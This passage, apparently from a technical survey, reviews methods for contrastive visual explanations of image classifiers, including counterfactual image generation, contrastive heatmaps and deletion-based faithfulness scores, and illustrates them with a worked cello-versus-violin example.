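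Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, apply patch swapping to misclassified images, with the correct class as the alternative. They observe that ordinary heatmaps of a bird often look much the same whether the classifier is right or wrong. Their method dims each cell and its surroundings in turn and records how far the prediction falls. It then replaces the cell that caused the largest fall with a similar one from 20 correctly classified images, and repeats this until the prediction is correct. The search fails if the prediction is still wrong after 100 rounds.

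The method then compares the grids before and after the swaps to make two heatmaps, one for the wrong class and one for the correct class. For a cactus wren that the network labelled a roadrunner, the roadrunner heatmap highlights the head and the cactus wren heatmap highlights the feet. Zhang, Yin and Lee conclude that the head led the network to label the bird a roadrunner, and that the feet are key to identifying it as a cactus wren.

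On bird photographs with ResNet-50, blurring the regions highlighted by the paper's method lowered the class score more than blurring those highlighted by any of the 12 other methods tested. The method scored 10.27, where lower is better, and the next best scored 11.14, although another table in the paper gives the method's score as 9.27. In a second test, which restored the highlighted regions to a blurred image, it scored 43.02, where higher is better, against 41.31 for the next best. With a different network, VGG-16, one other method did better on the second test, scoring 39.26 against 34.25. The paper describes the explanations as highly interpretable but doesn't test them on people.

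The choice of the first cell also matters, but the paper says only that it measures the fall in the model's "prediction". The method would start with the cello's strings, which don't separate "cello" from "violin", if this means the logit, and with the lower body if it means the probability.

### Painting a new image

A method that shows an altered photograph has to fill the space left by any feature it removes. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compared ways of doing this for ordinary saliency maps. Grey, blurred or random pixels produce images unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier's response to those images may be a poor guide to how it treats photographs. Filling the space with a generative model, which creates content that fits the surroundings, gave more compact maps with fewer stray marks outside the object.

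A generator may fill a removed region plausibly without producing a counterfactual. If the region is below a set of cello strings, the generator could paint the cello's body back in, because that is the most likely content. The method therefore has to steer the generator towards the alternative class.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which does this with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator to make images and a second network to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two networks against each other makes the generated images more realistic. StylEx's generator has internal coordinates that control how the image looks, and changing them one at a time can reveal which visual attributes affect the classifier's output.

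An ordinary GAN may never learn the detail that the classifier uses, such as a slight sign of disease in a medical image. In that case, no setting of the GAN's coordinates can show the detail. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training. The generator receives the classifier's intended output as an input, and it is penalized when the classifier's output differs between the original image and the rebuilt one. The penalty encourages the generator to keep what the classifier responds to, but the generator can still learn many other attributes.

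Most recent methods use diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from images and can make a new image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. DiME was the first method to use this process for visual counterfactuals, according to the review of earlier work in *FiRe* (2026). DiME adds noise to the original photograph, then removes it step by step, using the classifier's gradient at each step to push the image towards the alternative class.

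The classifier learned from clean images, but the intermediate images are noisy. Some methods estimate the clean image from the noisy one at each step. This saves computation, but *FiRe* warns that errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable. Other methods use a separate classifier trained to handle noise, so the gradients don't come from the classifier being explained.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier into the diffusion model, so a separate one isn't needed. The method uses named concepts that users can switch on and off, and the model then adjusts the relevant parts of the image. The explanations apply to the built-in classifier, not to one already in use.

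### Changes that nobody can see

A search for the smallest change that produces the alternative class can find one that explains nothing. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 255 steps between its lowest and highest values. Suppose that raising one number from its lowest to its highest value would shift the margin by only 0.004 on average. Changing every number by one step, in whichever direction lowers the margin, would then lower the margin by 150,528 × 0.004 / 255, or about 2.4. That is enough to change the classification from "cello" to "violin" with no visible change to the image.

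Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. The classifier gives it the alternative class, and it is very close to the original and looks like a real photograph. But people can't learn from it what separates the two classes, just as they can't from the sneaker that CEM turned into a "sandal".

Chang and colleagues found a related problem with saliency maps. Their maps had more stray marks when they searched for the smallest region whose replacement would lower the predicted class's score than when they searched for the smallest region that would preserve it. They suspect that the first task is too easy, because raising the score of any of the other 999 classes is enough. Naming the alternative class makes the task harder, but as the cello calculation shows, it doesn't rule out invisible changes.

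Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Looking in the Mirror* while training a generator. They penalized it for moving away from the original image, and it learned to add invisible noise. They instead developed Mirror-CFE, which computes the desired change inside the classifier and then learns to render it in the image.

Mirror-CFE treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror. Each image is a point in the space of the classifier's final features, and the margin is 0 everywhere on the boundary. With x for the original features and w for the predicted class's weights minus the alternative's, the method moves the point by

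x(k) = x − 2k × (margin / length of w squared) × w

(The paper's version omits one division by the length of w, so it is correct only if that length is 1.) The point reaches the mirror at k = 0.5. At k = 1, the full reflection, it is as far behind the mirror as it was in front, and the margin has the same size with the opposite sign. For the cello, k = 0.5 gives the first edit in the table of distances. At k = 1, the margin is −2, the neck has risen from 1 to 1.57, and the lower body has fallen from 1 to −0.71.

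A cello can't have a negative amount of body, so no photograph matches that point exactly. A generator has to produce the closest image it can. To make it less likely that the change is just invisible noise, Chowdhury and colleagues require distances between images to be roughly proportional to distances between the corresponding points. They also check the results by blurring them slightly, which should destroy invisible noise but preserve a visible edit.

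The table shows the share of counterfactuals that the classifier assigned to the alternative class before and after blurring. "First flip" is the first image in the sequence to receive the alternative class, and C3LT is an earlier generative method.

| Method | Digits: before | Digits: after | Clothes: before | Clothes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Mirror-CFE, first flip | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
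| Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The blur test is less reliable than these figures suggest. Chowdhury and colleagues show three first-flip images of clothes and shoes, and describe two of them as adversarial. In the third, a T-shirt grows the sleeves of a pullover. They also describe the blood cell they show as adversarial, even though 99% of the first-flip images of blood cells passed the test. Images from a standard adversarial attack on the blood cells passed equally often. A change can evidently survive blurring and still be too faint for people to interpret.

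The images stop looking adversarial as k approaches 1, because the changes grow larger. Mirror-CFE can animate the whole transition, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the changes that appear early are the most critical. The formula doesn't support this, because the lower body, neck and spike change in the same proportions at every step from "cello" to "violin". If one change becomes visible before another, that is because of how the generator draws them.

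Bender and colleagues point out that requiring realistic images doesn't solve the problem either. A classifier's output can have small, erratic dips even among images that look natural, and a search for the nearest flip may end up in one of them. Their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) first trains a copy of the classifier whose output varies more gradually. It then follows the copy's gradients, using a diffusion model to keep the image realistic, until the original classifier changes its prediction.

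To test whether a changed prediction is specific to one set of weights, Bender and colleagues train another copy of the classifier from a different random start and check whether the same altered image changes its prediction too. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of attempts that changed the original classifier's prediction, and the second is the percentage of those successes that also changed the copy's.

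| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 99 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 93 |
| Blond or not | 51 / 80 | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 91 / 98 |
| Synthetic squares | 3 / 100 | 32 / 28 | 24 / 37 | 100 / 96 |

The paper reports that SCE ranks first on the second measure in five of its six settings. It ranks first in only four according to the published numbers, because ACE scores 100% on the squares, though that score covers only the 3.4% of ACE's attempts that succeeded. SCE outperforms DiME and FastDiME by a large margin in most settings. But the test favors SCE, because SCE searches with one trained copy of the classifier and the test checks whether the resulting images change the prediction of another.

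Smoothing also changes what the explanation describes, because the erratic dips are part of the classifier. An engineer who wants to know how easily someone could fool the classifier needs to see them. SCE describes the classifier's broader tendencies, which are more useful to someone asking how it distinguishes blond from non-blond faces.

Bender and colleagues base their approach on older requirements that an explanation be faithful to the model, understandable to people and sufficient for them to act on. To make explanations understandable, they prefer to change few features, even if each changes a lot. For a face on the border between smiling and serious, they would rather change the mouth clearly than change many unrelated pixels faintly. To make explanations sufficient, SCE produces more than one counterfactual where it can and blocks each new search from repeating earlier changes.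 In the blond task, one counterfactual darkened the hair and another altered features associated with men or women, which suggests that the classifier was using those features as a shortcut.

They then measured whether counterfactuals help to repair a classifier. In one setting, they had added a copyright tag to the photographs so that it correlated with smiling, and the classifier learned to rely on it. A simulated user with access to the correct answers reviewed the counterfactuals, and the classifier was retrained using its corrections. With SCE, this removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors on images without the misleading correlation, compared with 37.8% for ACE and 3% for DiME. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several ways of correcting such shortcuts and found retraining on counterfactuals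 the most consistently effective. Bender helped to develop that approach, so this isn't independent confirmation. A person who has to recognise the shortcut without being given the answer may also do worse than the simulated user.

### Visible changes that the classifier ignores

Generators can fail in the opposite way by making changes that are easy to see but don't affect the prediction. Violins usually appear under someone's chin. A generator that has learned this may turn the cello into a violin by shrinking the body, removing the spike and adding a chin. The classifier in the example has no weight for chins, but a viewer could easily conclude that the chin made the difference.

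Chowdhury and colleagues observed that C3LT opened or closed the mouth in photographs of faces as intended but didn't always preserve the person's identity. The classifier only had to detect whether the mouth was open. Someone comparing the two faces would see many differences and have no way of knowing that only the mouth was relevant.

One can check each change by undoing it. In the violin picture, restoring the lower body gives scores of 6 for "cello" and 5 for "violin", and restoring the spike instead gives 4 and 3.5. Either step returns the prediction to "cello", while removing the chin leaves it at "violin". This check requires someone to separate the changes, which is hard when a generator has altered the lighting, outline and background together.

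Several methods try to prevent the extra changes. ACE compares the finished counterfactual with the original image and restores the original pixels in some areas. SCE does this at every step, because a single restoration at the end can spoil a good result. In the test with synthetic squares, Bender and colleagues switched off the mechanisms that keep changes sparse. The rate of successful flips stayed at 100%, but the score for changing only a few features fell from 95.4 to 61.7.

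*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) allows changes only inside a region fixed in advance. Users can draw the region themselves, for example around the bridge of the cello, and see whether a change there is enough. This rules out the chin, but the user has then partly decided the answer. If a change within the region produces "violin", the region can make the difference, but other regions may matter more, as the belly did for the crow.

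*MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to select the region to alter, and updates that region as the image changes. Nobody has to guess where to look, but the same gradients that can lead to an invisible change now also determine where changes may occur.

### What people draw

All these methods aim for a small change of some kind, on the assumption that people find small changes most informative. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, examined this by asking people to make counterfactuals themselves. They trained a network on handwritten digits and chose 50 of the 107 test images it mislabelled. Forty-two computer science students saw each image with the network's label and the correct one, for example a "5" that the network had labelled "3". The students could draw or erase pixels with a simple tool. The researchers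 asked half the students to edit the image "to help the program correctly label the image", and the other half to make the smallest possible changes that would do so.

The researchers then ran four methods on the same images. Min-Edit looks for the smallest sufficient change in pixels, and CEM searches for pertinent negatives. VLK also steers its search towards typical members of the correct class, while Revise searches among the images that a generator can produce.

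The students made much larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM or VLK. Revise's changes were larger than the students' on one measure of distance and about the same on another. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but these were still larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM and VLK. The students' finished digits tended to look like good examples of the correct class. They scored 0.94 on a confidence measure that averages many runs of the network with some units switched off at random, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for Min-Edit, CEM and VLK, and 0.33 for Revise.

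A pilot with five people and 30 quick drawings of objects showed the same tendency. When the network misclassified a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods either changed a few pixels with no visible effect or found no counterfactual. In both studies, people added more often than they erased.

For each image, Delaney and colleagues compared the average of all the human drawings with the output of each method. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so it may have made the human versions look more typical of their class. It can't explain why the human changes were larger, because the average drawing is never further from the original than the individual drawings are on average.

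The task may also have encouraged large edits. The students had to help a program, and they weren't shown when the network had changed its answer. If they couldn't tell how much they needed to change, it was sensible to draw an unmistakable 5. They also relied on their knowledge of digits rather than of the network, so a drawing that corrects the label may have little to do with why the network got it wrong.

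Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical members of the other class. The experiment shows what people draw, but participants did not compare or rate explanations, and it did not test which kind helps people understand a classifier. The result does count against the claim that people naturally give counterfactuals with the fewest pixel changes. Delaney and colleagues suggest that people look for minimal differences in meaningful features, such as rotor blades, instead of in pixels.

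On that view, the right edit for the cello is the third in the table of distances, which removes the whole lower body and the whole spike. This edit is larger than necessary by both measures of distance, but both changes are visible, and undoing either would return the prediction to "cello". A complete, typical violin would be a still larger change and easier to recognise, but it would also replace the strings and the neck, and viewers could not tell that those replacements were unnecessary.

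## Testing whether a contrastive explanation is true to the classifier

Researchers can check an altered image by running the classifier on it, but they have to test a heatmap indirectly, because a heatmap is meant to show which regions of a photograph matter and the classifier only scores the whole photograph. One of the simplest tests compares the heatmaps for two different classes.

### Maps that stay the same when the class changes

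*CASE* shows Grad-CAM maps that look almost identical for different classes of the same photograph. To find out how common this is, the researchers made one map for the classifier's top class and one for the runner-up. They kept the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and computed the share that the two had in common. For each network, they drew 1,000 validation images and discarded those it misclassified. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%.

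The table shows results for four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The four methods in the middle are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
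| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Grad-CAM's one pass, on DenseNet, depended on which layer the researchers used. They had computed the heatmaps from the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps are active for a typical class. When they used the final normalisation layer, where nearly all feature maps are active, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. People looking at a heatmap rarely know which layer it comes from.

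The 50% threshold is lenient. A method can pass even if nearly half of the pixels it highlights are the same for both classes. A method that highlighted a random 5% of the pixels for each class would pass easily, since two such selections would share only about 5% of their members. CASE also has a built-in advantage, because it removes what the predicted class's gradient shares with the gradients of often-confused classes, and the runner-up is likely to be one of those classes. Score-CAM's pass on ResNet is puzzling, since the paper describes some of the Score-CAM maps in its own ResNet examples as identical or absent. A blank map has no brightest pixels, so its overlap with another map may be low for reasons unrelated to the classes.

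A method can also fail the test even though its maps are correct. In the cello example, the strings add 3 to both the cello and the violin logits, so a correct pointwise map for either class is brightest on the strings. The overlap shows that such maps don't explain why the output is cello rather than violin, but each may still be true to its own logit.

Wang and colleagues ran a related check on their counterfactual-based maps by replacing the weights of a VGG network with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the last. They confirmed that the maps changed. A map that stayed the same would reflect the photograph rather than what the network had learned. Both checks can expose a bad method, but a map can vary with the class and the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

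### Deleting what the map highlights

In a deletion test, which is more demanding, the tester removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those brightest on the heatmap, and records how quickly the predicted class's score falls. If the heatmap highlights the important regions, the score should fall quickly. Testers usually summarize the result as the area under the score curve, where a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

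The table shows the effect of deleting the cello's features one at a time. The last column is the cello probability multiplied by one minus the violin probability, a score explained below.

| Deleted | Cello logit | Margin over violin | Cello probability | Violin probability | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.765 |
| Strings | 3 | 2 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.703 |
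| Lower body | 4 | 0.5 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.374 |
| Neck | 5 | 2.5 | 0.909 | 0.075 | 0.841 |
| Floor spike | 6 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.530 |

Deleting the strings lowers the cello logit by 3, more than any other deletion, but leaves its margin over the violin logit at 2. Deleting the lower body lowers the cello logit by only 2 but reduces the margin to 0.5. A map that correctly explains "cello rather than violin" therefore ranks the lower body first, and a deletion test based on the cello logit would give it a lower score for doing so.

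Most deletion tests use the probability, and this partly solves the problem because a class's probability already depends on the other classes. The lower body ranks first here, since deleting it lowers the cello probability by 0.29, while deleting the strings lowers it by 0.08. But a fall in the cello probability doesn't show which class gained. Deleting the strings also lowers the violin's probability slightly, and raises the banjo's from 0.016 to 0.107.

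*CASE* includes a test of this kind, which measures how far the predicted class's probability drops when the map's brightest pixels are removed from the image. CASE's maps did about as well as Grad-CAM's on all four networks. On ResNet, for example, the average drop was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM. LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better than CASE on VGG, though both had failed the overlap test there. The researchers suggest that features shared by several classes can affect the probability more than features specific to one. If so, the test can give a contrastive map a lower score for correctly leaving out shared features.

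### Scores that include the alternative class

Xie and colleagues, who developed the two-stage heatmaps for the cello picture, proposed two scores that take the alternative into account. Both use the contrastive score in the last column above. With r for the number of pixels deleted so far:

s(r) = p(predicted class) × (1 − p(alternative class))

If the alternative is a group of classes, their probabilities are added together. Let n be the number of pixels in the image, m the number that are at least half as bright on the map as its brightest pixel, and t 5% of n. The scores are then:

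CAUC = (s(0) + s(1) + ... + s(m − 1)) / n

CDROP = (s(0) − s(m)) / log2(1 + max(m, t) / t)

CAUC, the contrastive area under the curve, is low when s falls quickly. CDROP, the weighted drop in contrastive score, is high when deleting all the bright pixels lowers s a lot. Its denominator is 1 until the bright pixels cover more than 5% of the image, and grows beyond that point.

The real cello photograph shows how much this penalty matters. The two-stage map had 2,377 bright pixels and a CDROP of 0.505, while the ordinary Grad-CAM map had 12,402 bright pixels and a CDROP of 0.309. Assuming the usual 224 by 224 pixels for this network, the ordinary map lowered the contrastive score by about 0.79 in total and the two-stage map by about 0.51, so the penalty reversed their order. Xie and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that too many bright pixels distract people, and they base its logarithm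 on a law about how the strength of a sensation grows. Their concern is reasonable, but it is about readability, and CDROP combines readability and faithfulness in a single number.

Counting fewer pixels makes CAUC smaller, so Xie and colleagues count the same number of pixels for every map in a comparison. They use the number of bright pixels in the map that has the fewest. In their supplement, the same cello map scores 0.023 when they count 2,377 pixels and 0.0153 when they count 1,223. CAUC values from separate comparisons therefore can't be compared with each other.

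The two-stage maps had the best averages on both scores across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet50 and Grad-CAM as the starting point. SCOUT's multiplication rule did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM.

| Maps | CAUC (lower is better) | CDROP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Grad-CAM | 0.00754 | 0.0684 |
| SCOUT's multiplication rule | 0.00768 | 0.0522 |
| Two-stage contrast | 0.00578 | 0.0821 |

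The test contrasted each class with the others in its group of confusable classes. The two-stage maps make the same contrast, but the multiplied maps contrasted each class with all the other top classes. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from which classes were used as alternatives rather than from how well each method explains a contrast.

The contrastive score also depends on more than the contrast between the two classes. Deleting the strings lowers it from 0.765 to 0.703, although the margin between cello and violin stays the same, because some of the probability moves to banjo. The score also changes very little when an unlikely alternative becomes more likely. Suppose a deletion leaves the predicted class at 0.9 and raises the alternative from 0.001 to 0.01. The margin shrinks by 2.3, a large change, but the score only falls from 0.899 to 0.891.

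### A score that penalises the contrast

The class deviation score, or CDS, comes from Wang and colleagues, who designed it for altered images:

CDS = (fall in the predicted class's logit) / (1 + average change among all the other classes)

They measure the change in the denominator by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A high CDS means that the alteration lowered the probability of one class and left those of the other classes unchanged. But the alternative class is one of those others, so an alteration that turns a cello into a violin gets a lower score for raising the probability of "violin".

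The score ranks the wrong feature highest in the cello example. If the divergence is computed from the softmax over violin and banjo, deleting the strings scores about 2.3 and deleting the lower body about 2.0. Deleting the spike halves the margin but scores 0 because it leaves the cello logit unchanged.

Wang and colleagues' alterations scored 5.96 on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, compared with 4.43 for the next best method and 0.67 for a standard adversarial attack. Their search uses the same kind of algorithm as the attack, and it penalizes changes to the other logits, which is very close to what the score measures. The result doesn't show that people could see or interpret the alterations. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found that tiny, adversarial-like changes do better than genuine counterfactuals on several scores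 for altered images. They recommend combining scores that capture different qualities.

### Four scores for four questions

Elisha and colleagues argue that a map should be scored on the question it answers, and define one score for each of four questions. They black out the 10% of pixels that are brightest in the map, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. The score is the area under the curve of a quantity that depends on the question. In the table, A is the predicted class, B is the alternative, p is a probability before any pixels are blacked out, and q is the same probability afterwards. Higher is better for all four scores.

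| Score | Example question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive contrastivity score (CCS) | Why sports car and not convertible? | q(A) − q(B) |
| Class group contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | half of: p(A) − q(A), plus the average of q − p over the other cars |
| Pointwise group score (PGS) | Why car? | average of p − q over all cars |
| Contrastive group score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | half of: the average of p − q over cars, plus the average of q − p over trucks |

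Elisha and colleagues apply the first formula to the reverse map, which marks what favours B over A. The formula would be backwards if applied to the evidence for A, since deleting the evidence for a sports car should shrink its lead. For the cello, the reverse map highlights the neck, and deleting the neck widens the lead over "violin" from 0.75 to 0.83. CCS therefore tests the evidence for the alternative class, and only indirectly the evidence that decided the prediction.

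Elisha and colleagues prefer the difference in CCS to the product in CAUC and CDROP, which they consider harder to interpret. They also object to counting only pixels above a brightness threshold, because some methods produce dense maps and a threshold treats them unevenly. Fixed percentages avoid this problem. But the difference is as insensitive to a distant alternative as the product is. In the example above, it moves from 0.899 to 0.89.

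### The 2026 comparison

The comparison covered nine methods on four networks, two convolutional and two transformers, with photographs from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. It tested five methods on each type of network. Only iterated integrated attributions (IIA), which combines gradients from several layers, was tested on both. The alternative class was the next-highest-scoring class from the same WordNet group as the prediction. This rule can exclude the class that competes most closely with the prediction, such as "syringe" for the screwdriver.

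These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. SHAP and integrated gradients are older methods that assign credit to individual pixels.

| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | CDROP (× 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.4 | 7.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.5 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 | 31.6 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.9 | 5.63 |
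| Integrated gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.5 | 7.54 |

Contrasts between groups (CGS) scored higher than contrasts between sibling classes (CCS and CGC) for nearly every method and network. The formulas for these scores have different ranges, so the results don't support Elisha and colleagues' conclusion that it is easier to explain why something is a car and not a truck than why it is a sports car and not another car. They attribute the difference to the many features that sibling classes share, which is plausible.

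The class probabilities add up to at most 1, and every group has at least five classes. The average fall in probability over a group therefore can't exceed 0.2, which also limits PGS and CGS to 0.2. CCS can reach 1, and CGC a little over 0.6. By these limits the group scores should be the lowest in the table, yet they are the highest. The paper doesn't state the units, but if the scores are percentages, 46.17 and 36.4 are impossible under the printed formulas. Either the scale or the calculation must differ from what the paper describes. Until someone clears this up, CGS and CCS scores can't be compared directly.

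Comparing methods within a column is safer, because the formula and the photographs are the same for every method. IIA leads on all four new scores but comes only third on CDROP, on both convolutional networks and all three datasets. Elisha and colleagues call this surprising, since IIA's maps look focused and contrastive, and they take it as evidence that CDROP is flawed. CDROP does have weaknesses, but ranking IIA third isn't one of them, because their argument assumes that IIA is the best method, which the scores were meant to test. Three of the four researchers also helped to develop IIA.

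The new scores also conflict with the older ones elsewhere. On the convolutional networks, CCS ranks Grad-CAM above Score-CAM and SHAP above integrated gradients, while CAUC, CDROP, CDS and the ordinary deletion test all reverse both rankings. The gap between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM is small on most scores, so the choice between them would depend largely on which scoring formula is used.

### Black pixels and other ways to delete

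A more basic problem with deletion tests is that black, grey or blurred patches produce images unlike the training data. The scores may therefore fall because the image is unusual rather than because it has lost evidence. This matters even more for a contrast, since the patches may raise the scores of some classes more than others.

Elisha and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that they saw the same trends when they blurred the pixels, replaced them with noise or filled them with matching texture. They publish no figures for these variants. If the trends were the same, the ranking of the methods doesn't depend on the colour black. But all these replacements may share a fault, because a cello-shaped hole still has the outline of a cello, whatever fills it, and any image with 90% of its pixels replaced is far from a normal photograph.

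Replacing part of an image can also fail to remove the evidence there. The crow's black belly was the strongest evidence for "crow" rather than "magpie", but blacking it out leaves it black, and blurring it changes little. A correct map would then score worse on a deletion test for highlighting the belly. The same difficulty arose with pertinent negatives, which required choosing a colour to represent the absence of a feature.

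Instead of blanking out the highlighted region, a tester can fill it with the matching region of a counterfactual image from the alternative class. For example, a crow could be given a magpie's white belly. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) generates such an image for each photograph and uses the pair to evaluate heatmaps. The edited image is closer to a real photograph than one with a blank region, but the test now depends on the generator. If the generator has also made an invisible adversarial change in the region, the margin will fall even if the visible difference doesn't affect the classifier's output.

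### What a good score establishes

A good deletion score shows that removing regions in the map's order, with a particular filling, changed the chosen quantity faster than removing them in the comparison orders. This is evidence about the classifier, which a map's appearance can't provide. The score is stronger evidence for how a method performs on average than for any single map. In *CASE*, the drop on ResNet averaged 0.141 with a standard deviation of 0.256, so the effect varied widely between photographs.

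A small lead is weak evidence that a method is better, even on average. Wang and colleagues combined insertion and deletion into one score. With ResNet-50, their maps scored 40.06 and the next best method scored 39.95. According to their supplement, they used the same type of score to choose how to mix their two kinds of map. In that trial, changing the mix from 70:30 to 50:50 lowered the score by about 1.5 points, many times their reported lead of 0.11.

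Agreement with human knowledge is a different standard from faithfulness to the classifier. Wang and Vasconcelos scored SCOUT on bird parts partly because experiments with people are cumbersome and hard to repeat. Such scores measure whether a map is reasonable for teaching people about birds. If a classifier told two albatrosses apart by the sea behind them, a faithful map would highlight the sea and score badly.

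No test can compare a map with the correct answer, because that would require already knowing how the classifier reached its decision. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations in *Unifying VXAI* and found no agreed set of measures. They also point out that when a heatmap looks wrong, viewers can't tell whether the classifier or the method that drew the map is at fault. A sensible-looking map can also mislead, since a faulty method can draw one for a faulty classifier. Deletion tests help because they don't depend on whether the map looks sensible.

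Deletion tests still only test whole regions. Deleting an albatross's throat removes its colour, texture and shape together, so a good score doesn't show which of them the classifier used. And when the thickness and spacing of the cello's strings cancel out on the contrastive map, deleting the strings leaves the margin at 2. The map then passes the test even though it omits two of the strongest pieces of evidence in the photograph.

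## What follows from a contrastive explanation and what readers add to it

Readers can draw false conclusions from a heatmap even when it is completely faithful. Suppose the contrastive map of the cello photograph is exactly right. For "cello" rather than "violin", it assigns +1.5 to the lower body, +1 to the floor spike, 0 to the strings and −0.5 to the neck. These values add up to the margin of 2. Readers could still draw several conclusions that this map doesn't support.

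### Conclusions that don't follow

The strings matter even though they are blank on the map. They supply half of the cello logit, and deleting them cuts the lead over "banjo" from 4 to 2. They can also help decide the label. With the lower body covered, "cello" still leads with 4, against 3.5 for "violin" and 2 for "banjo", but covering the strings as well leaves "cello" and "banjo" tied at 1. A blank region can also be evidence for the alternative. Many heatmaps set negative values to zero, so the neck looks the same as the strings, although it favours "violin".

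Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, doubt that a score of zero has a fixed meaning. They work with artificial data whose labels follow logical rules, such as AND and OR, so they know which inputs can matter. They report that many saliency methods gave scores above zero to inputs with no bearing on the label, and that every method they analysed missed some relevant information. Redundant inputs are one cause. If either of two inputs is enough for a label, deleting just one doesn't change the label, and a method may mark both, one or neither. Photographs also contain plenty of redundancy, though the study's data were not photographs.

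A contrastive explanation can mark a region that the classifier doesn't use to recognise cellos. The spike, for example, only lowers the violin logit. Deleting it reduces the cello probability from 0.867 to 0.721, so the spike in one sense supports the prediction, but only because "violin" is one of the classes. If the classifier had the same weights and only the classes "cello" and "banjo", the cello probability would be 0.982 with or without the spike.

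Covering the brightest region doesn't always change the label, though a reader might expect it to. Here the lower body is the brightest, but covering it only cuts the margin to 0.5. If the neck favoured "violin" by 1.1 instead of 0.5, the margin before anything is covered would be 1.4, and covering the lower body would put "violin" ahead. A map that hides negative values looks the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether covering the lower body would change the label.

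The map also doesn't apply to other alternatives. A reader who applied it to the contrast with "banjo" would be right about the lower body but wrong about the strings and the spike.

Readers can also mistake what a map shows about the classifier for a fact about the objects. The spike is a real difference, since cellos have one and violins don't, but a faithful map can mark the background too, like the sea behind the albatrosses. Parts that the map leaves blank may still differ between the objects. Cello strings are longer and thicker than violin strings, but they are blank on the map because this classifier gives them the same weight for both classes.

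A convincing map also does not show that the prediction is correct. A double bass, like a cello, has strings, a neck, a large lower body and a spike. If a photograph of a double bass fully activated all four features, the logits and the map would be the same as for the cello photograph, and the label "cello" would be wrong. A method can also produce a map for a class that the classifier rejected. For the cello photograph, the map for "violin" rather than "cello" marks the neck, and when stretched to the full range of colours, it looks as definite as the map for the actual prediction.

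### Conclusions that do follow

The table lists conclusions that the cello map does support, with the conditions each one needs.

| Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The lower body contributes more than the spike to the lead of "cello" over "violin". | The map explains the whole margin, and the reader knows both classes. |
| Covering the lower body cuts that lead from 2 to 0.5. | The map comes with figures, the effects of the regions add up, and covering a region really removes its features. |
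| Covering the lower body and the spike ends the prediction "cello". | The same. A class other than "violin" might take over. |
| The strings favour "violin" over "banjo" by 2. | The reader also has the map against "banjo", and both maps use one scale and keep negative values. |

The last conclusion comes from subtracting one map from the other. The strings contribute 2 to the lead of "cello" over "banjo" and 0 to its lead over "violin", so they contribute 2 to the lead of "violin" over "banjo". Two contrastive maps with the same predicted class therefore give a third, but only if nobody has rescaled them separately.

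In a deep network, the effects of regions rarely add up exactly, so it is safer to conclude how regions rank than how much each one matters. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that it is unclear whether an input with a score of 8 matters twice as much as one with a score of 4, or whether a score of 5 means the same in two different samples.

A visual counterfactual supports a firmer but narrower conclusion. If the classifier labels the altered image "violin", the changes together were enough to produce that label, though some, such as the added chin, may have been unnecessary.

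### The alternative a reader supplies

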